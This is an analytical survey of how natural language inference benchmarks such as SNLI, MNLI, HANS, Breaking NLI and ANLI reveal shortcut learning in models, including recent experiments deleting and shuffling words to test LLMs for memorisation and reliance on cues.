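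Hypothesis length is also a cue to the label. Half of SNLI's hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Some workers apparently wrote entailments by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailments, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral hypotheses and contradictions. If the three labels are equally common, about 96% of the hypotheses made up entirely of the premise's words are entailments, so a model can easily learn to treat word overlap as proof of entailment.

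### Guessing the label without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MNLI, it scored 53.9% for text from the same genres as the training data and 52.3% for other genres, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

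In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak et al. (2018) did the same with a neural network on ten datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of them.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote them for a given label | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| MNLI | Crowd workers wrote them for a given label | 35.5 | 55.5 |
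| SPR | Templates, such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing" | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| SciTail | Science questions and their answer options | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| SICK | Rules applied to existing sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| DPR | The premise with its pronoun replaced by a noun | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. Its largest gains relative to that baseline were on the two datasets with hypotheses that people were asked to write. Cues can also come from sources other than human writers, since the network beat the best published result on SPR, 80.6%. It gained nothing over the baseline on DPR, even though each DPR hypothesis repeats nearly the whole premise, so a dataset can avoid such cues.

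A model can label hypotheses correctly without the premise even when the data isn't flawed. Poliak and colleagues allow that the model may be using knowledge of the world, which is part of understanding language. For example, a reader hardly needs a premise to judge "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes." This doesn't explain success on SNLI, where the hypotheses describe photos and nobody can know without the premise whether a stranger was asleep.

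LLMs reproduce these habits when they write hypotheses. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained classifiers on SNLI's hypotheses and tested them on an NLI set written by GPT-4. A BERT classifier scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on GPT-4's items, and a simple word-based classifier scored 64% and 82%. GPT-4's hypotheses therefore gave the label away more often than the crowd workers' did. GPT-4 may have seen SNLI in training, or the task may lead any writer to the same easy solutions. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4 also uses these cues when it labels a pair.

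### How far full models relied on the cues

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into easy items, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard items, which it had mislabelled. The table shows accuracy in percent for three neural models older than BERT and for the best of the later fine-tuned models that Gupta and colleagues tested.

| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, hard | MNLI, all | MNLI, hard |
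|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 64.1 |
| Best later model | 92.1 | 85.5 | 91.5 | 88.4 |

The first three rows support a weaker conclusion than the one Gururangan and colleagues drew, which was that the models relied heavily on the cues. FastText scores zero on the hard items by definition, so a model that had learned only fastText's cues would score close to zero on them, well below the third that guessing would give. DIIN's 72.7% on those items must therefore come mostly from comparing the two sentences. The cues still helped, since DIIN scored 93.4% on the easy items, but part of the 21-point difference may have nothing to do with shortcuts, because some hard items are probably hard for people too.

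Later models have narrowed the gap. DIIN lost 13.8 points on SNLI's hard items and 12.9 on MNLI's, compared with 6.6 and 3.0 for the best later models. A model can narrow the gap while still using the cues, as long as it gives the premise more weight when the two conflict.

Filtering easy items out of the training data is a limited fix because it can create new shortcuts. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels. The easy items are also correct individually. A model needs to learn that a dog is an animal, and the problem is only how often "animal" appears with one label.

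### Replacing one word

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, built a test set, usually called Breaking NLI, on which word overlap does not help a model predict the label. They took premises from SNLI's training set and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase. For example, changing "The man is holding a saxophone" to "The man is holding an electric guitar" gives a contradiction, while replacing "sad" with "unhappy" gives an entailment. Every new word already occurred in SNLI's training data, so unseen words cannot explain a model's errors. A filter removed odd substitutions, such as "Syria" for "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan, and three crowd workers checked each remaining pair.

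The task is easy for people. Glockner and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI. The models were much less accurate than on SNLI. Accuracy fell from 84.7% to 51.9% for Decomposable Attention, from 86.0% to 62.2% for Residual-Stacked-Encoder, and from 87.9% to 65.6% for ESIM. The table shows their accuracy for some categories of replaced word.

| Category | Example | Correct label | Decomposable Attention | Residual-Stacked-Encoder | ESIM |
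|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinals | fifth – 16th | Contradiction | 2.1 | 5.4 | 21.0 |
| Countries | Mexico – Peru | Contradiction | 15.2 | 66.2 | 25.4 |
| Colours | red – blue | Contradiction | 85.0 | 87.0 | 96.1 |
| Synonyms | happy – joyful | Entailment | 97.5 | 86.1 | 99.7 |

The low scores on ordinals make the high scores on synonyms less impressive. A model can get every synonym example right without knowing what any of the words mean, by answering "entailment" whenever two sentences look almost the same.

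Colours were easy because they are common in SNLI. ESIM's accuracy was 40.2% on word pairs that never appeared in a contradiction in its training data, 70.6% on pairs that appeared one to four times and 98.5% on those that appeared at least 100 times. It could learn that two words exclude each other, but it needed training examples of nearly every pair. Its initial word vectors did not help, because words that occur in similar contexts, such as "Mexico" and "Peru", get similar vectors. Decomposable Attention, which could not adjust its vectors, did worse the more similar the two words were.

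A serious flaw in Breaking NLI, which Glockner and colleagues acknowledge, is that 7,164 of its 8,193 items are contradictions. A program that always answers "contradiction" would score 87.4%. That is better than every system in the original comparison, including one that looks up the two words in WordNet (85.8%) and a neural model with WordNet built in (83.5%). A score on this test therefore means little unless it is well above 87%.

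The best fine-tuned model in the study by Gupta and colleagues scored 97.9%, above both that threshold and the estimated human score. Models of several types and sizes did similarly well, so the high scores probably came from pre-training on large amounts of text, which ESIM and the others lacked. For example, a model could learn from pre-training text about race results, rather than from SNLI, that fifth place and 16th place are different.

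### Adding a tautology

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) generated test sets automatically and used them to evaluate six sentence encoders of the time. According to the survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), they first analysed the errors of strong models, then wrote programs to produce items that would provoke similar errors. The table lists five of the tests and the highest accuracy on each among Gupta and colleagues' highly accurate fine-tuned models. The best of these models score about 91% on unedited MNLI items.

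| Test | Edit | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 76.8% |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 83.1% |
| Antonym | One word replaced with its opposite, which creates a contradiction | 89.1% |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added to the premise five times | 89.5% |
| Spelling | Letters swapped, or one replaced by a neighbouring key | 89.7–90.6% |

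A sixth test uses pairs that require reasoning about numbers.

The edits in the first two rows both add a short statement that is true whatever the premise says, so neither can change the label. Yet the version with "false" and "not" lowers accuracy by about six points more, as we would expect if the models had learned to associate negation with contradiction. The six points are approximate because the best score in each row may come from a different model, but the difference is about the same on MNLI's other genres (77.4% against 82.9%).

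By contrast, the best models lose at most two points from spelling errors here, far less than the roughly 17 that BERT lost from a single typo in Moradi and Samwald's sentiment test. So on NLI, the fine-tuned models had largely overcome spelling errors, but a meaningless "not" still misled them.

A poor result on such a test can have two causes. The model may be unable to handle the edit, or its training data may have contained nothing like it. *Beyond Leaderboards* describes a method by Liu and colleagues for telling these apart, which trains the model on part of the stress test and tests it on the rest. If accuracy recovers, the training data lacked such examples; otherwise, the model has a deeper limitation. ESIM's rapid improvement on word pairs it had seen a few times indicates that it lacked examples. Recovery proves little, however, when the edit adds a fixed phrase such as "and false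 is not true", because the model could learn to ignore the phrase and still mishandle "not" everywhere else.

LLMs may be less affected by such additions. In Aluguvelly's experiment, slang fillers at the end of MNLI hypotheses hurt GPT-4o-mini's performance less than RoBERTa-large's. Fillers differ from tautologies, but both test whether a model can ignore words that add nothing to the claim.

### Hypotheses made from the premise's own words

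HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019, targets the overlap cue. Every hypothesis consists of words from the premise, so overlap does not help predict the label. Half of the items are labelled "entailment" and the other half "non-entailment". The test has three parts, one for each rule of thumb that a model might have learned. In each of the illustrative examples below, the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

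| Part | The faulty rule | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | The lawyer thanked the singer. | The singer thanked the lawyer. |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The singer behind the lawyer smiled. | The lawyer smiled. |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete clause inside it | If the singer smiled, the lawyer left. | The singer smiled. |

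A model that used the rules would do well on SNLI, where about 96% of hypotheses with complete overlap are entailments, by the estimate above. HANS contains many hypotheses with complete overlap that are not entailments.

The best overall HANS score that Gupta and colleagues report, 98.9%, can't be right. It would mean the test is solved, but their best scores on its three parts are 98.9% for lexical overlap, 71.2% for constituents and 70.3% for subsequences, which average 80.1%. Their appendix shows that these three scores come from three different models, so no single model can have scored above about 80% overall. The overall figure seems to be the lexical overlap score repeated. Their overall figures for the stress tests and for another diagnostic set also equal the highest score in any one category.

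A score of 70% on HANS is not strong, because guessing between its two labels scores 50%. A model that recognised every entailment would reach 70% by getting only 40% of the non-entailments right, so it would still follow the faulty rule on most of the non-entailments.

The best evidence on the cause comes from changing the training data. Gupta and colleagues' T5-11B model trained on WANLI, a dataset created by crowd workers and a language model together, scored 97.8% on the subsequence part. None of the highly accurate models trained on SNLI or MNLI, including other versions of T5-11B, scored above 70.3% on that part. The WANLI model also scored 79.1% on constituents and 99.0% on lexical overlap, for 92.0% overall. The same network can learn to handle these sentences, so the earlier failure came from the older datasets rather than a limit of the model.

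Gupta and colleagues conclude that the WANLI model does not break on any part of HANS, because it scores at least as high on every part as on WANLI's own test set (78.3%). This comparison slightly overstates how well the model does on the constituent part, where it scores 79.1%, because guessing would get 50% on HANS, which has two labels, but only 33% on WANLI, which has three. Adjusted for chance, the model gets 58% of the way from guessing to a perfect score on the constituent part, compared with 67% on WANLI.

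Despite its better training data, the WANLI model scored lower than the models trained on the older datasets on Breaking NLI (78.3% against 97.9%), MNLI's hard items (79.3% against 88.4%) and its worst stress test (43.2% against 76.8%). Some of these losses may reflect different labelling conventions rather than weaker reasoning, but they make it hard to call the model more robust in general, even though it avoids one shortcut that the others learned.

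### Label conventions and prompted models

Those conventions matter even more for an LLM, which hasn't been trained on any one dataset's definition of contradiction. In Breaking NLI, the sentence about a man holding a saxophone contradicts the one about a man holding an electric guitar only if both describe the same event and the premise mentions the main thing he is holding. SNLI's annotators were told to assume the same event. Older NLI datasets did not make that assumption, and Glockner and colleagues note that such pairs would be neutral there. It is sensible for an LLM to answer "neutral" because a president can visit both Alabama and Mississippi, but a model that does so will get most of this test wrong unless the prompt states the assumption.

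HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so a model prompted with the three usual labels has one too many. The natural solution is to count both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. The model then isn't penalized for confusing those two labels, which is a common error on MNLI, so its HANS and MNLI scores aren't directly comparable. Random guessing among the three labels still scores 50%, because HANS is evenly split between its two labels and guessing gets a third of the entailments and two thirds of the non-entailments right.

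Gupta and colleagues also ran one prompted model, Mistral-7B, on these tests, with eight solved examples in the prompt. It scored 77.8% on Breaking NLI, less than a program that always answers "contradiction". It scored between 54.3% and 58.9% on the three parts of HANS, and between 37.9% and 76.2% on the stress tests. In another set of results, it scored only 46.7% on MNLI and almost exactly 50% on every part of HANS, as a model would if it gave nearly all the HANS items the same answer.

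Mistral-7B may have failed on HANS simply because it could not do NLI, so its result does not prove that LLMs follow the overlap rule. Even with eight examples, it labelled only 60% of ordinary MNLI pairs correctly, and Gupta and colleagues did not consider it accurate enough for stress testing. Newer LLMs are much more accurate on ordinary pairs, so a low HANS score from one of them would be much stronger evidence that it follows the rule.

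### Items that people wrote to fool a model

ANLI's items target the errors of particular models. Each writer received a premise and a label, and tried to write a hypothesis that a model would label differently. When the writer succeeded, other people checked whether the assigned label was correct. Collection took place in three rounds, using BERT in the first and stronger models based on RoBERTa in the second and third.

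*Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports RoBERTa's results after training on ANLI's roughly 163,000 training items. The table compares these results, again in percent, with those of later models not trained on ANLI.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on ANLI | 71.3 | 43.3 | 43.0 |
| RoBERTa, trained on ANLI's hypotheses only | 51.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 |
| Best fine-tuned model in Gupta and colleagues | 66.0 | 53.5 | 49.6 |
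| T5-11B, trained on WANLI | 70.1 | 58.9 | 52.7 |
| Mistral-7B, eight examples in the prompt | 48.0 | 44.9 | 45.6 |

In rounds 2 and 3, RoBERTa scored barely higher with the premise than without it. *Adversarial NLI* concludes that the test items are very difficult. It argues that poor training items are not the cause, because RoBERTa scored about 86% on MNLI after training on ANLI alone, as well as BERT did after training on nearly six times as many SNLI and MNLI pairs.

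They are difficult for RoBERTa, certainly, but people selected them for that. Let A be the model that the writers tried to fool and B another model. If an item enters the test only when A gets it wrong, B's error rate on the test is

P(B wrong | A wrong) = P(both wrong) / P(A wrong)

Suppose that models A and B each get 20% of the candidate items wrong, and that the test keeps only the items A gets wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 4% of the candidates, so B's error rate on the test is 4 / 20 = 20%. If they tend to make the same mistakes and are both wrong on 12%, B's error rate is 12 / 20 = 60%. B's score drops from 80% to 40% with no change in its ability. A model's score on such a test therefore depends on its similarity to the opponent, here A, as well as on its skill, and RoBERTa was about as similar to its opponent as a model can be.

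Selecting the items that a model gets wrong also concentrates labeling errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate items are mislabeled, and a model finds the true answer to 80% of the items in both the correctly labeled and mislabeled groups. It fails on 190 of the 950 correctly labeled items. It is also marked wrong on at least 40 of the 50 mislabeled items, because its correct answers don't match the labels. Mislabeled items therefore rise from 5% of the candidates to at least 17% of the test set, and human checks have to remove them.

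Selection doesn't fully explain ANLI's difficulty, however. Gupta and colleagues tested 19 fine-tuned models from five families, most of which had no close relation to ANLI's opponents, and on round 3 none came near its ordinary accuracy. Items that fooled RoBERTa were also hard for these models. Mistral-7B's scores on the three rounds, by contrast, are within about three points of each other. This could mean that the later rounds are harder only for models that resemble RoBERTa, but Mistral-7B scores so low on all three that there is little room for a difference.

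ANLI's hypotheses also still contain cues to the label. A classifier that sees only the hypotheses scores above the one-third accuracy expected from guessing, and after training on ANLI it also labels 52% to 55% of MNLI pairs correctly. FastText reached about the same accuracy after training on MNLI itself. ANLI's writers were trying to fool a model, but they apparently still used some of the same phrases as MNLI's writers.

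The same formula affects comparisons between encoders and LLMs. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's test, Qwen3.8-27B was level with RoBERTa-base on MNLI but 19 points ahead of a larger RoBERTa on ANLI. The 19-point gap probably overstates Qwen's lead, because writers chose most of the ANLI items to exploit RoBERTa's weaknesses and none to exploit Qwen's. Qwen may well still be much better at difficult inferences, and its 75% on items that were too hard for every fine-tuned model in the earlier study is a real advance. A fairer comparison would add a round of items written to fool Qwen and test both models on all the rounds.

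## Deleting and shuffling words

Deleting every noun from a test item, or shuffling its words, removes much of the information a reader needs to understand it. A model that stays accurate anyway may have memorized the item or may be relying on shortcuts in the remaining words.

Deleting words sometimes leaves enough information to infer the correct label. *NLI Data Sanity Check* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2021) lists MNLI pairs that BERT labelled correctly with the nouns removed. In one, the premise is "To be sure, not all are." and the hypothesis is "Every single is a." A careful reader could also call that a contradiction, because "not all" conflicts with "every single". In another, the premise is "The, or Where the?" and the hypothesis is "The of saving." The correct label is entailment, but it is hard to see how anyone could infer that from the remaining words.

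### What fine-tuned encoders kept

Talman and colleagues deleted words by class, using a tagger (a program that labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on) on both sentences of every pair. They then took a BERT model trained on intact MNLI pairs and tested it on the edited ones. Retention (R) is the share of above-chance accuracy that remains after the edit.

| Words removed | Number removed from the test set | Accuracy | R |
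|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.7% | 100% |
| Determiners | 32,921 | 79.3% | 91% |
| Verbs | 57,914 | 74.0% | 81% |
| Adverbs | 17,639 | 72.4% | 78% |
| Nouns | 81,882 | 69.8% | 72% |
| All except nouns and verbs | 183,498 | 52.9% | 39% |

Removing adverbs lowered accuracy nearly as much as removing nouns, even though there are less than a quarter as many adverbs. Much of this effect probably comes from "not" and "never", which the tagging scheme counts as adverbs.

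Results differed on ANLI, whose hypotheses people wrote to fool a model. Deleting nouns lowered the accuracy of a RoBERTa-large model trained on ANLI from 73.8% to 43.7% on round 1 and from 44.4% to 32.4%, just below chance, on round 3. Talman and colleagues concluded that ANLI contains fewer leftover cues than MNLI and is the better test.

Deleting words lowered accuracy on sentiment analysis only a little. *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2022) repeated the deletions on eight GLUE tasks with RoBERTa-base. The model's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 94.6% to 87.3% without nouns and to 89.3% without verbs, so it kept 84% and 88% of its above-chance accuracy, respectively. These scores are not very suspicious, since a film review without nouns often still contains words like "awful" or "compelling".

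When the adjectives were deleted too, RoBERTa still labelled 672 of the 872 reviews (77%) correctly. This result is harder to explain, because a standard list of positive and negative words indicated the right verdict in only 125 of those 672. The model must have used clues that the list misses, and it may also have inferred some of the deleted words. In a separate test on news sentences, it guessed a hidden noun correctly 34% of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact, and 15% of the time when all the other nouns were missing.

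Talman and Chatzikyriakidis write that human readers found many of these damaged items difficult or impossible to label. But neither of the two earlier papers reports a test with readers, so nobody knows how much of a model's remaining accuracy on noun-free text a person could match. There is some evidence for shuffled text.

### Shuffled sentences and human readers

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled both sentences of each MNLI pair in 100 different ways, leaving no word in its original position. For 98.7% of the pairs, RoBERTa-large gave the correct label to at least one of the 100 versions. This figure proves little, because a program guessing at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts.

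Other results in the same study are more informative. RoBERTa correctly labelled 71% of the shuffled versions of pairs it had labelled correctly when intact, and 38% of the shuffled versions of pairs it had got wrong. These rates imply an accuracy of about 67% on shuffled pairs, compared with 90.6% on intact ones, so the model kept roughly 59% of its above-chance accuracy.

Two NLI experts labelled 200 of the shuffled pairs and scored 58% and 38%. RoBERTa scored 100% on the same pairs, but only because the researchers had selected versions that it labelled correctly. Half of the 200 came from pairs that RoBERTa had also labelled correctly when they were intact. On these, the better expert scored 65%, not far below RoBERTa's usual 71% on shuffled versions of such pairs, and the other scored 41%. Two people whose scores differ this much are too few to establish how well humans read scrambled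 text.

In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021), crowd workers gave the correct label to 77% of intact NLI pairs but only 35% of damaged ones, which is close to guessing. Some of the damaged pairs had random or repeated words in place of the original ones, so the 35% doesn't measure the effect of shuffling alone. When only the hypothesis was shuffled, RoBERTa-base kept its original answer on 79% of MNLI pairs.

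The same study found that RoBERTa can easily learn to recognise scrambled text. When the researchers added a fourth label, "invalid", and trained the model on damaged examples, it identified 97% of the damaged MNLI pairs, while its accuracy on intact pairs fell by only about two points. Ordinary training includes no scrambled sentences and no such label, so it doesn't teach models to recognise such text.

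Word order mattered little for sentiment. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) took reviews that the encoders BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT had labelled correctly and shuffled the words. The models gave the same label 84% of the time. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar trained RoBERTa only on shuffled reviews, and it scored 92% on intact ones, about two points below a normally trained model.

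A model can legitimately keep its right answer after the words are shuffled if their original order can be worked out. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, contrast sentences where this is possible with sentences where it isn't. The words "Sam", "throws", "the" and "rock" fit together in only one sensible way, whereas "Sam", "beats" and "John" could mean that either person won. A model trained to restore word order succeeded on 95% of sentences of the first kind and 51% of the second.

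To measure how much a scrambled version t reveals about the original sentence s, Chen and colleagues used pointwise mutual information:

PMI(s, t) = log₂ [q(s | t) / p(s)]

Here p(s) is the probability that a language model gives the original sentence, and q(s | t) is the probability that the reordering model gives it when given the scrambled words. A high value means that the words largely determine their order. RoBERTa tended to keep its answer more often when this value was high, although the 95% interval for the overall effect just includes zero. The relationship varied by task. On SST-2, RoBERTa nearly always kept its answer, regardless of the value. On RTE, a small NLI dataset with two labels, it kept its answer about as often as chance when the order was hard to recover.

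LLMs may not need to restore the order of shuffled words to understand them. *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024) found that shuffling the words in the facts LLMs needed for a chain of reasoning had minimal effect on their performance, and suggests that the models may repair the order internally. However, *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) found that LLMs often explained a scrambled fixed expression correctly but failed to rebuild its exact order. Understanding scrambled text and restoring its order are apparently separate skills, but neither study tests them separately on NLI.

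### The same edits on eight LLMs

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis updated the deletion and shuffling tests. They first repeated the older experiments, and all eight of their MNLI scores for BERT and RoBERTa came within 0.6 points of the published ones. They also found a fault in the older work. A RoBERTa model trained on RTE with the nouns removed had scored 47.3% on intact pairs, exactly the share of entailments in the test set, so it had probably given every pair the same answer. When they repeated the experiment, the model scored 62.9%.

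They then tested eight LLMs. They ran four open models themselves, using all 19 edits. Eight of these edits delete one word class, six delete several, three shuffle single words or short phrases, one removes the premise, and one swaps the two sentences. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3 on nine of the edits, and Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, on five.

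The table gives accuracy on intact items and R after two of the edits. ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds. R is calculated from plain accuracy for RoBERTa, Mistral and Grok and, for the other models, from centred accuracy, which removes a model's general preference for one answer. The RoBERTa results are from the base model for MNLI and from a large model trained on ANLI for the other columns.

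| Model | MNLI, intact | R, no nouns | R, shuffled | ANLI, intact | R, no nouns | R, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72% | – | 56.1% | 24% | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 46% | 75.2% | 29% | 15% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 52% | 61.6% | 19% | 2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 52% | 51.4% | 14% | 2% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 32% | 55.6% | 25% | 18% |
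| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 46% | 71.4% | 26% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 42% | 57.7% | 25% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | – | 63.6% | 23% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 43% | – | 77.9% | 38% | – |

When the nouns are removed, every model that answers directly keeps more of its performance on MNLI (36% to 72%) than on ANLI (14% to 29%), so the earlier contrast between the datasets holds for LLMs. Model size has little effect on retention. The two OLMo models, which were trained on the same data, differ in retention by only two points on MNLI and five on ANLI, although the larger one is ten points more accurate on intact ANLI items. On SST-2, models again keep most of their performance.

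The researchers used one prompt for each task. Different wording could change a model's scores, but it is unlikely to reverse a contrast that appears in so many models, including an encoder that uses no prompt.

An encoder can adapt to text without nouns if its training data have none either, which raised RoBERTa's accuracy on noun-free MNLI from 72.8% to 77.7%. The OLMo LLMs, however, did not consistently do better with five noun-free examples in the prompt than with five intact ones.

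Grok 4.7 seems to be an exception, with 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis say all the other systems keep at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI, but their own figures don't quite support this, since the ratio is 1.6 for Mistral and 1.9 for Muse Glimmer. Grok was also tested on only 400 items per task. By a rough calculation, the uncertainty in its five-point gap is about 15 points either way, so its true gap could easily be 13 points, the same as for Mistral, the only other LLM scored on plain accuracy. A test of one model on so few items can't show that reasoning removes the contrast between MNLI and ANLI.

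### What memorisation and shortcuts predict

MNLI has been public for years, so LLMs may have memorised its test items. If so, deleting or shuffling words should reduce accuracy less on items whose text occurs in the training data than on other items, and newly written items should show no such benefit.

If the models use shortcuts instead, exposure to the text shouldn't matter. Items solvable from the hypothesis alone should be the most robust, at least until an edit deletes the cues. New items written with the same cues should be as robust as old ones.

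The two explanations partly overlap. RoBERTa learned shortcuts from MNLI's training set without seeing any test items, and an LLM could have done the same if its training data included that set. Exposure would then affect the LLM's results through learned shortcuts rather than memorized items.

### Searching for signs of exposure

The simplest check for memorization is to have a model fill in a missing word from a test item. Qwen3.8-27B recovered 43% to 70% of the missing words in tasks with two sentences, but this is not strong evidence of memorization because the model could often copy the word from the other sentence. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid only words that occur nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to between 23% and 35%, with 29% for MNLI and 34% for the first round of ANLI.

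Another indicator, Min-K%++, is based on the least probable words in a text. If the model assigns even those a fairly high probability, the text may have been in its training data. For OLMo 3 32B, the first two rounds of ANLI scored highest, at about −1.1 and −1.0, while MNLI scored −1.9. Qwen showed no such pattern.

OLMo's developers publish its training data, so the researchers also searched it directly for 13-token sequences from each premise and hypothesis. They found 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round but only 21% of those in MNLI. Those ANLI premises come from Wikipedia, which explains both this result and the Min-K%++ scores. The researchers found 18 of MNLI's 448 longer hypotheses.

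The finding about hypotheses is more important, because a model trained on only the Wikipedia passage can't have memorised whether a particular hypothesis follows from it. OLMo's training data apparently contained few of the hypotheses, yet the two OLMo models have the highest retention of all the LLMs on noun-free MNLI. However, the search would miss copies in a different format, and it covered only the data for OLMo 2 because no index existed for OLMo 3.

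RTE provides further evidence against memorisation. Like MNLI, it is an old public dataset, and the search found about the same share of its premises as of MNLI's (24%). If exposure made models robust, they should keep about as much on RTE as on MNLI when nouns are deleted. But the open LLMs keep only 29% to 40% on RTE, compared with 47% to 70% on MNLI. The shortcut explanation predicts this low retention, because a classifier that sees only RTE's hypotheses does no better than guessing.

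Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also compared items with familiar and unfamiliar premises. Across four models, four sets of items and five edits, the difference was statistically significant in seven of 80 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about four. Those seven differences were not all in the same direction, and the average difference was less than a point. This is good evidence that knowing the source text doesn't help. It is weaker evidence about whether remembering whole items helps, because there were too few familiar hypotheses to compare in the same way.

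### Items solvable from the hypothesis alone

To test the shortcut explanation, the researchers used a simple classifier given only the hypothesis to split the items into easy and hard ones, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. The classifier labelled 54% of MNLI items and 42% to 43% of ANLI items correctly. The researchers then compared how much accuracy the LLMs lost on the easy and hard items.

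On MNLI, the three models with the highest retention lost less on the easy items. For OLMo 3 32B, the difference was 7.5 points without nouns, 10.2 with shuffled words and 18.1 without the premise. The corresponding differences for the smaller OLMo model were 4.0, 6.7 and 17.0 points. For Qwen, the difference without nouns was 2.0 points.

The result changed when an edit kept only nouns and verbs, which also deleted "not", "no" and "never". Accuracy now fell 2.3 to 4.4 points more on the easy items than on the hard ones. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis describe this as a reversal, but accuracy on the easy items was also higher before the edit. OLMo 3 32B, for example, scored 93.6% on the easy items and 87.4% on the hard ones, so its accuracy would have had to fall 6.2 points more on the easy items for the two scores to become equal. The easy items therefore lost much of their advantage but did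 not become harder than the others.

When the input includes adverbs as well as nouns and verbs, the four open models' retention rises by 19 to 24 points on MNLI but only 1 to 5 on ANLI. Adding adjectives instead of adverbs raises it by 16 to 19 points on MNLI and 5 to 15 on ANLI. Adverbs, which include "not", are therefore unusually useful on MNLI.

This doesn't prove that the models use "not" as a shortcut, because "not" is also part of a sentence's meaning. Suppose the premise is "The council approved the plan" and the hypothesis is "The council did not approve the plan". If only nouns and verbs remain, the hypothesis seems to agree with the premise, and any reader would choose the wrong label. If only the nouns are missing, the reader can still see "approved" in one sentence and "did not approve" in the other. A model that compared the two sentences properly would therefore show some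 of the same pattern.

Removing the premise avoids this problem because it leaves nothing to compare with the hypothesis. On MNLI, six LLMs given only the hypothesis kept 17% to 39% of their above-chance accuracy, so they can use such cues. The same six kept 47% to 70% with the nouns removed from both sentences. Much of that accuracy must come from the remaining words of the premise, whether through a cue such as word overlap or through real inference.

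The other five LLMs don't show a consistent advantage for easy MNLI items. Muse Glimmer showed one after only two of the edits, and DeepSeek only when the premise was removed. Mistral and Grok showed none, and GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy items when the nouns were removed. The training data of the commercial models are unknown, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis can't rule out that these models memorised MNLI. It may also be that only some models learned patterns specific to MNLI in training. The three that show the advantage all score about 89% on intact MNLI, like a fine-tuned encoder, while the other five score between 67% and 82%. OLMo 3 7B beats GPT-4o by seven points on MNLI but trails it by 20 on ANLI, which would be odd if OLMo had learned only general NLI skills.

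### Newly written items

The most direct test uses items that no model can have been trained on. The researchers took sentences from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and discarded any that shared a 13-token sequence with OLMo's data. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, which were not among the models tested, wrote hypotheses in two styles. For the first, they followed MNLI's instructions and were given examples from it. For the second, they had to avoid known cues, such as negation in contradictions. After human checks, 168 items in MNLI's style and 148 written to avoid cues remained. Another 52 pairs came from revisions of Wikipedia articles, for a total of 368.

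The table gives R for the two styles after two edits.

| Model | No nouns: MNLI style | No nouns: cue-free | Only nouns and verbs: MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs: cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
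| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50% | 42% | – | – |

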